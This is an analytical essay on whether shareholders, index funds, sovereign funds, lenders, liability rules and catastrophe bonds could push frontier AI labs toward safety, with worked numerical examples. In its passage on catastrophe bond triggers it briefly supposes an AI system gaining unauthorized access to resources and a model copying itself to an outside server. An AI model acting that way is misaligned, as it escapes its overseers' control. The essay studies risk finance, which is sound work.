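Gosling's *Universal owners and climate change* notes that limiting warming to 1.5°C may not be best for a diversified portfolio. The uncertainty is greater for AI, because nobody has a damage model comparable to the ones climate economists use.

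One of Tallarita's objections, that investors heavily discount the distant future, is much weaker for AI. A fund owning 1 percent of the world economy would pay $809 million today for a $1 trillion benefit in 2150 if it discounted at 2 percent a year, but only about $2 million at the 7 percent typical of the stock market. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually expect it much sooner. A loss ten years away keeps about half its weight at 7 percent and four-fifths at 2 percent, so discounting is no reason to ignore it.

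Conflicts between funds are harder to dismiss. One manager runs hundreds of funds and owes a duty to the investors in each. What helps its whole-market fund may hurt its technology fund, which might resemble the 7.5 percent row. Tallarita found that many of the index funds that hold the most Exxon shares could lose money from a climate measure even if it raised the value of the market as a whole.

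A lab's directors also owe their duty to the lab, not to the other companies its shareholders own. Gordon (2023) replies that law and practice have already moved away from considering one firm at a time. Anthropic's directors have more room than most to consider wider interests, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

Fees may be the largest obstacle to index fund managers pressing labs on safety. Suppose a manager holds 5 percent of a $60 trillion market and charges 0.05 percent a year. If it could cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that would halve the market's value, its clients would gain $1.5 billion on average. The manager's expected fees would rise by $750,000 a year, enough to pay a few specialists. It also wouldn't lose clients to rival index funds by doing nothing, since those funds would fall as far.

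Index funds could follow another investor's lead. In 2021 a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on Exxon's board with index funds' votes. But in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, Coffee concludes from that campaign that hedge funds make poor leaders for this kind of activism, and that diversified investors are reluctant to join groups or spend money.

Acting together has also become legally risky. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, accusing them of using their stakes in rival coal companies to cut coal output. Investors who pressed several labs at once to slow down could face a similar accusation. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned large shareholders that they could lose access to the simpler reporting rules for passive investors if they pressured managers, for example by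 making their votes for directors depend on a policy change.

BlackRock also has a commercial reason not to press labs on safety. It belongs to a partnership with Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX that buys and builds AI data centers, and private funds of that kind usually pay their managers far higher fees than index funds do.

### What shareholders have asked for

In the United States, a shareholder who has held enough stock for long enough can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes rarely bind the board, but directors don't like to lose them or come close. AI proposals had some early success. A proposal for a report on misinformation won 21 percent of votes at Microsoft in December 2023 (covered in Fortune, 2024). Two months later, a proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI won 37.5 percent, according to Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*.

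Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has since fallen from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. By comparison, Condon reports average support of 41 percent for 2017 proposals asking energy companies to test their plans against a 2°C limit on warming. In the table, Microsoft's figures come from the official results of its last meeting (Microsoft, 2025), the figure for Alphabet's misinformation proposal comes from Alphabet's 2026 ballot results, and the other 2026 figures come from Glass Lewis.

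| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether its checks stop customers from abusing human rights | 26.3% |
| | Report on risks from improper use of data in AI | 13.4% |
| | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% |
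| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on improper use of data in AI | 12.3% |
| | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on improper use of data in AI | 10.2% |

No proposal in the table is about losing control of a model, a model helping someone build a weapon, or when a lab should stop training, though some of the language comes close. The data proposal at Microsoft, listed in the investor network PRI's database as *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, covers risks to "public welfare", but only those from misused data. The supporting text for the misinformation proposal at Alphabet, also in the PRI database, quotes a reviewer's warning of disinformation "on a catastrophic scale".

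The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee could have covered catastrophic risk, since it concerned who on the board is responsible for AI. In their statement in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, its supporters mainly cited lawsuits and the cost of settling them. Glass Lewis attributes the weak result partly to concern that audit committees are already overloaded, and partly to investors' reluctance to overrule a board without a clear problem.

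These percentages understate support among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold 52.9 and 60.8 percent of the votes, respectively. If the founders voted against the data proposals, about 26 percent of the other votes at each company were in favor. On the same assumption, only about 8 percent of outside votes supported the change to Alphabet's audit committee, so founder control doesn't explain that proposal's low support.

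The largest index managers seem to have done little to press labs on safety. Vanguard reported that it supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on in the United States in the 2024 season, and BlackRock supported about 4 percent of such proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024. At Microsoft, the three largest managers own about a fifth of the shares, or around 30 percent of the votes that shareholders usually cast. None of the AI proposals there in 2025 won that much, so none of them can have had the support of all three.

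Votes don't show all investor pressure, because investors also meet managers in private. Condon treats withdrawn proposals as a sign of success, since shareholders often drop a request once the board agrees to it. In 2018 they withdrew 12 of 20 climate proposals of one type for that reason. Private pressure on AI safety may exist, but no lab or fund has described a case where it changed a decision about a model.

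Filing proposals is also getting harder. For the 2026 season, the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, but four still reached a vote. In 2026 it excluded seven, and none of those reached a vote. The SEC now wants to end federal oversight of such proposals, although Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' rights to file them through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

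Microsoft shareholders will vote on another human rights proposal at the company's next meeting, on December 8, 2026. The text published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic peace and justice group, covers "customer misuse" of Microsoft's AI and cloud products. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. That is still a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

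Anthropic hasn't held an annual meeting since it listed. Under the current federal rule, someone who first bought shares at the listing would need to hold at least $25,000 worth for a year before filing a proposal, and the founders would control the vote on it.

### What investors say about frontier AI

Investors' published guidance on AI, like their proposals, largely leaves out frontier safety. Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, wrote in Institutional Investor in 2026 that the industry's work on "responsible AI" covers bias, privacy and jobs, but that frontier safety has almost no comparable frameworks or working groups. He wants pension funds to treat frontier safety like credit risk, where they would never rely on a borrower's own description of its finances. They could ask who outside a company can verify its controls, who has the authority to halt a model, and whether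 anyone has ever used it.

Calvello admits that his position is weaker than that of an investor in a listed company. A pension fund usually invests in a private lab through a venture fund, so it has no vote and learns only what the venture fund chooses to tell it. His column is also just one trustee's opinion, so it is better evidence of what pension funds aren't doing than of what they will do.

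The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and on 60 interviews. It found that the AI governance field paid little attention to what investors could do, so the neglect is mutual. Most roundtable participants worked on listed shares, so until November 2026 they had no direct say at any independent frontier lab.

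Many pension funds are still exposed to the labs. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* identified at least 182 that had invested in companies developing high-risk AI, in a sample that included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The report focused on military use, which investors do respond to. At Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces, 56 percent of votes from outside the company favored a human rights assessment, according to one of the Microsoft filers. Shareholders who object to military use can cite identifiable victims and existing law, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

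### Sovereign funds

Norway's sovereign fund, the world's largest, owns about 1.5 percent of all listed shares, so it is close to the whole-market owner that the theory describes. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the fund backed a proposal asking Alphabet to report on how governments might use its products for surveillance and targeting. This was an unusually firm position for an investor of its size, but the proposal was about the misuse of cloud services, not the danger of the models themselves.

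Abu Dhabi's MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC buy large stakes directly from labs, and none of them has announced a safety condition on its investments. The three funds have different aims. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to speed up the development and use of AI, and it has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority, which invests the country's gas wealth for future generations, has put money into Anthropic and xAI. GIC manages Singapore's reserves and judges its performance by returns over 20 years. It co-led the $30 billion round that Anthropic raised in February 2026.

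GIC's long horizon does not guarantee caution, because a small country can own a sizable part of a lab while suffering only a small part of a global disaster. Suppose a state owns 1 percent of the lab in the example and its people would bear a thousandth of the 5,000. The state gains 0.3 from speed and loses 7 in a disaster, so it prefers care only when p is above about 4.3 percent. It is more cautious than an ordinary shareholder but would still accept over seven times the risk that society would. If the lab also agreed to build data centers in the country, the threshold would be higher.

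Sovereign funds may also have influence outside their contracts. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf after earlier reluctance. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers, and he worried that the hope of further investment could give them some soft power over the company. If he was right, a fund could use that power to ask for more safety testing, but also for chips, data centers or looser rules on who may use the models.

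### Would selling the shares work?

Investors who can't change a company may want to sell their shares, but index funds must hold whatever is in the index. Gordon also points out that any shares sold go to another investor. He thinks divestment makes sense for a diversified investor only if it reduces the shared risk more than staying and voting would.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen tried to measure what leaving does, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse a company's shares, the rest must hold more of them and want a higher return for the extra risk. That raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money. The effect depends mainly on how much wealth leaves, how large a part of the market the company is, and how closely its shares move with others. A common approximation is

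extra return ≈ A × x × [w/(1 − w)] × σ² × (1 − ρ²)

where A is investors' risk aversion, x is the company's share of the market, w is the fraction of wealth that refuses to hold it, σ is the volatility of its shares and ρ is their correlation with the rest of the market.

If a tenth of all investors refused to hold shares in a lab that makes up 3 percent of the market, the others would demand about 0.11 percentage points more return a year. This assumes that the shares have a volatility of 50 percent and a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market, and that investors have a risk aversion of 2. If investors had required a 12 percent return and expected 3 percent growth, the share price would fall by a little over 1 percent, less than it often moves in a day. If half of all investors refused, the price would fall by about 10 percent. Berk and van Binsbergen found that refusals by the socially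 motivated investors of their time had too small an effect to change what companies did, and they advised such investors to buy shares and use their votes.

Private funding might be more sensitive to an investor pulling out, since a handful of funds supply most of each round and replacing one is harder than finding a buyer for listed shares. But when investors want more shares than a lab is selling, as Altman said they did in 2026, another fund takes the place of one that leaves.

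*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting them. It finds that voting works better when most investors care even slightly about other people and own only a little of each company. The earlier lab example shows why. Suppose an investor has $10,000 in the careful lab and votes on whether it should go fast, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Going fast would earn her about $1,650 on average, but if the lab is the size of OpenAI, the expected harm to outsiders is around $310 billion. She would vote against going fast even if she valued a stranger's dollar at a hundred-millionth of her own. If she sold her shares instead, someone who didn't care about outsiders would buy them, and the lab would go fast anyway.

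Individual shareholders rarely get to vote on a particular AI model. Fund managers cast most of their votes for them, and although the largest managers now let some clients choose a general voting policy, those clients still aren't asked about specific models. Of the big companies with a direct stake in a frontier lab, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder, so their outside investors could in principle win such a vote. It would then be up to those companies to use whatever influence they have over OpenAI and Anthropic.

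## Do lenders restrain labs more than shareholders do?

Lenders should be more cautious than shareholders, because they gain nothing extra when a lab's gamble pays off.

In the earlier example, a careful lab is worth 170 for certain, and a fast lab is worth 200 or, with probability p, nothing. Suppose the lab owes a lender 100. The lender gets 100 if the lab is careful and an average of 100 × (1 − p) if it is fast, so the lender prefers care whenever p is above zero. The indebted lab's shareholders prefer care only when p is above 30 percent.

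But a lender will accept the risk for a higher rate. To break even on a fast lab, it needs a repayment R such that

(1 − p) × R = 100

At p = 5 percent, R is about 105. After paying R, shareholders expect 200 × (1 − p) − 100 from speed and 70 from care, so they prefer care when p is above 15 percent, the same threshold as for a lab with no debt. A lender that knows the risk and charges the right rate therefore only cancels the extra incentive to take risks that its own loan created. Society's threshold is still 0.58 percent, because neither lenders nor shareholders pay for harm to outsiders.

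Lenders should at least notice a small risk more easily than shareholders do. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that destroys a lab is hard to detect in its share price. But a lender that would lose its whole loan should charge 0.1 percentage points more interest for that risk, which is a tenth of the credit spread if the lab borrows at 1 point above government bonds.

### Who lends, and at what rate

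Labs do much of their borrowing indirectly, by renting chips and data centers from companies that borrowed to buy or build them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of such debt tied to Anthropic. In the largest deal, investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can fall back on the racks if it stops paying. Five other projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use.

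CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, borrows in its own name. Its *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026), the contract for its June bond sale, lists what it paid on earlier bonds.

| Debt | Amount | Yearly interest | Who else covers lenders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chip vehicle, senior debt | $6 billion | 1 point above government bonds | Broadcom |
| | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
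| Anthropic's chip vehicle, junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Nobody |
| Lake Mariner, one of the five data center projects | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Google, in part |
| CoreWeave, ordinary notes, April 2026 | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | Its subsidiaries |
| CoreWeave, convertible notes, April 2026 | $4 billion | 1.75% | Its subsidiaries |

These lenders clearly charge for risk. CoreWeave's 9.625 percent is more than 4.5 points above even the 5 percent that ten-year government bonds paid in September. If lenders expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that spread would cover a chance of default of almost 8 percent a year. An extra 0.1 points for catastrophe would be undetectable in a spread that large. Only the lenders that Broadcom protects have rates low enough to reveal such a charge, because the unprotected ones charge so much for the ordinary risk of default.

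Some lenders also stand to gain from spectacular success. Buyers of CoreWeave's convertible notes accepted 8 percentage points less interest than buyers of its ordinary notes that month, because they can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises. Like any option, that right is worth more when the share price is more uncertain.

Other companies have borrowed in the expectation that OpenAI will succeed. Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. By December, the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default had risen to about 1.3% of the amount insured, the highest since 2009. Oracle's bondholders, like SoftBank's, depend partly on OpenAI's success but have no contract with OpenAI that would let them set conditions.

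Banks also lend to labs directly. Anthropic's revolving credit line, which it can draw on, repay and draw on again, was likely to exceed its target of roughly $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The line was $2.5 billion the year before. 李 relays the same Bloomberg report in *IPO临近“弹药库”加码！Anthropic被曝拟将信贷额度扩大至超百亿美元* and explains that banks were competing to lend partly to win work on the coming share sale. The most eager banks were to commit about $1.25 billion each. A bank that wins work on the share sale earns more if the company goes public at a high price, so its gain isn't capped the way a lender's usually is. It also has little leverage over a company that already had $131 billion in cash.

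Lenders haven't restricted funding either. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and raised much of the debt before its revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of the labs' computing in the near term. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced another $63 billion for chips that a new financing vehicle will lease to Anthropic.

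### Losses that fall on someone else

If Anthropic defaults on the first chip deal, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays the senior lenders what they are still owed, up to $29 billion. Those lenders supplied 87 percent of the money. They would lose almost nothing if a catastrophe destroyed Anthropic, provided Broadcom could pay, so they have more reason to study Broadcom's accounts than Anthropic's safety tests. Bondholders who expected large banks to be rescued were in a similar position, but here a private company has promised in writing to cover the debt.

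The junior lenders can be repaid only from the rent and the racks of chips. If Anthropic failed for commercial reasons, another lab would probably rent the chips. After an AI catastrophe, governments might restrict every lab, which would make the chips hard to rent or sell. Junior lenders therefore have good reason to fear a disaster that shuts down the industry, but they would lose just as much if governments shut it down as a precaution.

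When The Information asked a panel of financiers at one of its conferences what risks worried them, they were almost silent at first. One investor mentioned slower growth in demand. Jim Prusko of Magnetar, a big backer of CoreWeave, mentioned regulation and a political backlash against data centers. Others raised xAI's weak finances and slow adoption by businesses. None of the answers reported was about a model causing harm. One panel is a small sample, but its answers are consistent with the fall in chip shares in September in response to a call for caution.

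Leasing also leaves less for victims to claim. The vehicle owns the racks, so people who won damages against Anthropic couldn't force their sale. Even when a lab owns its equipment, a lender with a claim on it is usually paid before victims in a bankruptcy.

Lenders may also hope for government help. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop, or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance chips and let companies borrow more against them. She soon wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman added that OpenAI didn't have or want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying other labs would replace any that failed.

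Lenders may still expect a rescue despite these denials, since investors in large banks kept expecting rescues after Congress had tried to rule them out. Sacks gave a good reason not to rescue one lab, but it is a weaker reason not to rescue the lenders if several labs and their landlords defaulted together. Still, rates of 8 or 9 percent suggest that the most exposed lenders aren't counting on much help.

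### Broadcom's three roles

Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, lends it money and owns part of it. The loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Zinner reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20, 2026.

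Broadcom makes the loan by accepting notes instead of rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, but Rijo found that notes issued in what the contract calls a breach period carry 13 percent. If a note ran for five years, each dollar of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 at the lower rate and $1.90 at the higher one. The notes can also be converted into shares, which would give Broadcom part of the gain from a spectacular success.

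Broadcom would lose about $72 billion if Anthropic failed after drawing all the notes, Broadcom had to pay the senior lenders the full $29 billion, and Anthropic's shares became worthless. That figure excludes Broadcom's support for the October deal. By the earlier test for strategic partners, if a slowdown cost Broadcom $4 billion in profit, Broadcom would prefer the slowdown only if it cut the chance of such a loss by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

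But Broadcom could easily lose more than $4 billion in profit. Anthropic should become its largest computing customer in 2027, and Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips that fiscal year. If a slowdown cost Broadcom $15 billion, the risk would have to fall by more than 20 points to make up for the loss. An ordinary lender that lost confidence in Anthropic could stop lending, but Broadcom would also be turning away a huge customer.

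Anthropic warned buyers of its shares about Broadcom's "potential conflicts of interest", mainly because these conflicts might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. In principle, the same arrangement would let Broadcom withhold equipment or credit from a reckless lab, but nobody has reported Broadcom trying to do so.

### Do fixed payments push a lab to release sooner?

When a lab owes rent on computers whether or not it uses them, the rent works much like debt. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These payments come due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out when Anthropic can leave the contracts.

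| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | As above, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

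Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments depend on what they include. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz read the same filing as showing roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses the total from the November amendment, which includes some obligations other than computing. Of that total, $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030.

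In theory, a bill that a lab must pay either way shouldn't affect when it releases a model. An earlier release that would bring in an extra $5 billion does so whether the lab owes nothing or $70 billion. But fixed payments could double what a lab loses by delaying, compared with paying only for the computing it uses. Anthropic makes a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, so a lab like it that paid by use might gain only about $2.5 billion from the earlier release. If it had already paid for computers that would otherwise stand idle, it would gain the full $5 billion.

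The pressure is much greater if the lab might run out of money. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash after its listing. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year, it would have about $530 billion to spend by the end of 2030. That would cover the $451.6 billion but leave only about $80 billion for everything else. If revenue halved, it would fall about $60 billion short. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Its customers have committed to far less. In June they had about $10.8 billion left to pay under existing contracts, and many can leave with little or no notice.

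A cash shortage could also make itself worse. Anthropic warned that certain missed payments or other breaches could make much of its lease debt due at once and limit its use of the Broadcom notes to pay that debt. So the notes would help Anthropic through a pause it could afford, but might not be available in a crisis.

Some chip supply also depends on commercial success. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*, Anthropic can use the added capacity only if it continues to do well commercially. A lab that held back its best model for a year might lose chips as well as revenue.

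A lab that owes large fixed payments can still act cautiously. OpenAI had promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, but it still paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. More contracts like the one with SpaceXAI, which either side can end at short notice, would make a long pause cheaper. But they would also let the supplier withdraw, and SpaceXAI owns a rival lab.

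### What covenants and ratings test

CoreWeave's June bond contract has 17 sections of covenants. They limit how much more the company can borrow, what it can pay its shareholders, which assets it can sell or pledge to other lenders, and its dealings with related companies. They also cover changes of control and regular reports to bondholders. None of the section headings covers the safety of AI models, which isn't surprising because CoreWeave mostly rents out computers. None covers what customers do with those computers either.

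Some of the covenants end if CoreWeave reaches investment grade, meaning rating agencies think it is unlikely to default. The agencies look for the same kinds of trouble. In September 2025 Moody's warned that Oracle depended on a few AI companies to pay for its new data centers and that its debt would grow faster than its earnings. The agencies would consider a dangerous model if it led to lost sales, lawsuits or new rules.

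No one has reported lending to a lab on terms that depend on how safe its models are. This may be partly because a lender can calculate a debt ratio from audited accounts and has no comparable figure for catastrophic risk. But lenders do look beyond the accounts when the law gives them a reason to. American banks commonly ask for a pollution inspection before lending against industrial land, since they could end up owning the site.

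### When lenders had to pay for pollution

The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay for its cleanup. It exempts lenders that hold a claim on the site only to secure a loan and don't take part in managing it, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *CERCLA Lender Liability Exemption* (2007). In 1984, the EPA found asbestos and several hundred drums of chemicals at a bankrupt cloth-printing company's plant in Georgia. It cleaned up the plant and tested the exemption by suing Fleet Factors, which had lent the company money.

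American Banker's *Ruling guides lenders in preserving exemption from cleanup liability* recounts that in 1990 a federal appeals court said a lender could be liable if it merely had the "capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste. The trial court later wrote, in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), that this standard had "stirred the financial community". Lenders had reason to object, because nearly any strict loan contract gives them some such capacity. A bank could protect itself by setting fewer conditions, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

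The EPA wrote a rule to protect lenders from liability, but a court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress enacted most of the rule in 1996. McLane's *Federal Law Clarification of Lender Liability* explains that a lender is not liable if it took no part in management before it seized the property and then makes reasonable efforts to sell it. The 1996 law also lets lenders write environmental conditions into a loan and enforce them without becoming liable. A law that made lenders liable for AI accidents would need similar protections, or lenders might avoid learning anything about a lab's safety.

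Making lenders liable can also lead to more accidents when they can't see what the borrower does. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, shows this in a model of a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Suppose a company borrows 100 for a project that will be worth 200 if all goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which would do 400 of harm. Taking care costs the owners 4 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. A lender that isn't liable for the harm and expects the owners to take care asks for about 105 back, which leaves them 95 if all goes well. Care raises their chance of keeping that 95 by 5 percentage points, which is worth about 4.7 to them, so they take it. A liable lender must also cover an expected 20 of harm, so it asks for about 126 and leaves the owners 74. Care is then worth only 3.7 to them, so they skip it, and making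 the lender liable has doubled the chance of an accident. The lender foresees this and asks for about 156 instead.

If the harm were 5,000 instead of 400, no repayment the project could afford would cover the lender's risk, so the lender would refuse the loan. People who want lenders to act as gatekeepers would call that a success, but a lab that could sell shares instead would still go ahead.

In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, his reply to Lewis and Sappington's (2001) comment on his article, Pitchford (2001) wrote that the perverse effect is weaker when lenders are wealthy and have bargaining power. A lender that can dictate terms may choose to leave the owners enough profit to make taking care worthwhile. In 2026 lenders competed to finance the labs, so they were in a poor position to dictate terms, and liability would more likely have made the labs' borrowing more expensive.

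Pitchford found that partial liability for lenders, or an equivalent rule requiring owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money, worked best. In the example, if the owners supplied 60 of the 100, the lender would ask for only 42 back and care would be worth almost 8 to the owners. But Anthropic already gets much of its money from shareholders, and in the earlier lab example even a lab with no debt prefers care only when the chance of catastrophe is above 15 percent.

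## Could investors be made to bear the cost of an AI catastrophe?

Neither debt nor lender liability closes the gap between the risk a lab's owners would accept and the risk society would accept. The fast lab in the example is worth 200 and could do 5,000 of harm to outsiders. Its shareholders prefer care only when the chance of disaster is above 15 percent, while society prefers it above 0.58 percent.

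Several proposals would make investors pay for some of the 5,000. The table shows how much each would lower the 15 percent if it worked as intended. As before, 200 stands for OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, so $20 billion is 3.2.

| Proposal | Who pays for the harm | When it costs the lab or its owners money | Shareholders prefer care above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The lab, until its assets run out | After a court case | 15% |
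| $500 million of catastrophe bonds | The bonds' buyers | Every year, as interest | Just under 15% |
| $20 billion of insurance | Insurers | Every year, as premiums | 14.8% |
| Shareholders can lose their stake and the same amount again | Shareholders | After the lab fails | 7.5% |
| Five equal labs cover one another's unpaid damages | The other four labs | After the lab fails | 15%, or 3% if the five decided together |
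| Shareholders owe all the harm | Shareholders | After the lab fails | 0.58% |

Labs could try to buy the bonds and some of the insurance without any new law, but neither would change the preferences of the labs' owners much. The rules in the last three rows would need legislation, and investors would have good reasons to evade them.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI disasters. A lab would set up a separate company to sell the bond and hold the buyers' money as collateral in safe assets. The lab would pay the buyers interest every year. If a defined AI disaster happened, the collateral would go toward damages and the buyers would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the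 bond matured.

Bond buyers want to earn much more than their expected loss, because the loss is rare, total and hard to estimate. On past catastrophe bonds they have earned roughly two to five times the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a large markup for novelty, so a lab would pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. At that rate, five labs each spending $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

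Suppose a single lab sells $500 million of bonds with a 1 percent yearly chance of total loss, and buyers want a spread of 4 percent. The lab pays $20 million a year. If it then halves the risk, and buyers still want four times the expected loss, it saves

$500 million × 4 × (1% − 0.5%) = $10 million a year

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every 80 minutes. If releasing a model sooner raised one month's revenue by 1 percent, Anthropic would gain about $56 million.

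One advantage of the bond is that it can give a lab a larger financial reward for reducing risk. A lab that covered the same $500 million itself would expect to lose $5 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $2.5 million a year. Because bond buyers charge four times the expected loss, the same reduction would save a lab with the bond $10 million a year. But this works only if the interest rate adjusts to the lab's behavior. If the rate were fixed for three years, for example, the lab would save nothing by becoming safer in that time, and bondholders would pay for its first $500 million of harm.

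AI Frontiers therefore proposes a surcharge that rises and falls with an independent index of each lab's safety, built from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The scheme would depend on that index. Labs would have a financial reason to do well on whatever it measured, and if they paid for the ratings they could shop for a lenient rater, as the banks that sold mortgage securities did before 2008. A neutral body could assign raters in rotation to limit this shopping, but the raters would still lack data comparable to the century of storms that hurricane modelers work from.

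A lab also has little reason to buy the bond voluntarily, since it would be paying $20 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million. Some companies pay such a markup to avoid a ruinous bill, but $500 million wouldn't ruin a frontier lab. Regulators could require the cover, but a lab would need $50 billion of bonds before halving the risk saved it $1 billion a year. That is roughly the size of the whole catastrophe bond market in 2025, and AI Frontiers hopes for $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years.

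### What would set off the payment?

If the bond pays when a court awards damages, the money will probably go to the right people, but possibly years late. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources above some limit, would be much faster, but someone has to guess in advance which events signal a catastrophe. The bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was responsible, but careful labs would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

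The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how badly a measurable trigger can fit a real disaster. The Bank sold them in 2017 with a trigger based on deaths, growth in cases and spread between countries. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for the coronavirus, but only once the outbreak was about three months old.

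Another version, called AI risk bonds, lets the lab choose the trigger. Its supporters argue that outsiders can't foresee every way an AI system might go wrong, and that buyers will demand more interest if the trigger is vague or too narrow. They seem right about vague triggers but wrong about narrow ones. Buyers lose money only when the trigger fires, so they should accept less interest on a bond whose trigger is unlikely to fire. A lab could get a cheap bond and a good reputation by insuring against an unlikely event. Independent auditors could object, but they would be working against the interests of both the lab and the buyers.

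Labs would also hold most of the evidence about whether a trigger had been met. If an engineer found signs that a model had copied itself to an outside server, the finding might start a dispute over $500 million.

Even with a perfect trigger, the bond's interest rate wouldn't reflect how bad a disaster would be, because buyers would lose the same $500 million whether the harm was $1 billion or $10 trillion. A lab that eliminated a 0.01 percent yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster would prevent 100 times as much harm on average as one that eliminated a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, but it would save only a hundredth as much interest. Buyers would charge nothing for the risk of extinction, since they would have no use for the money if it happened.

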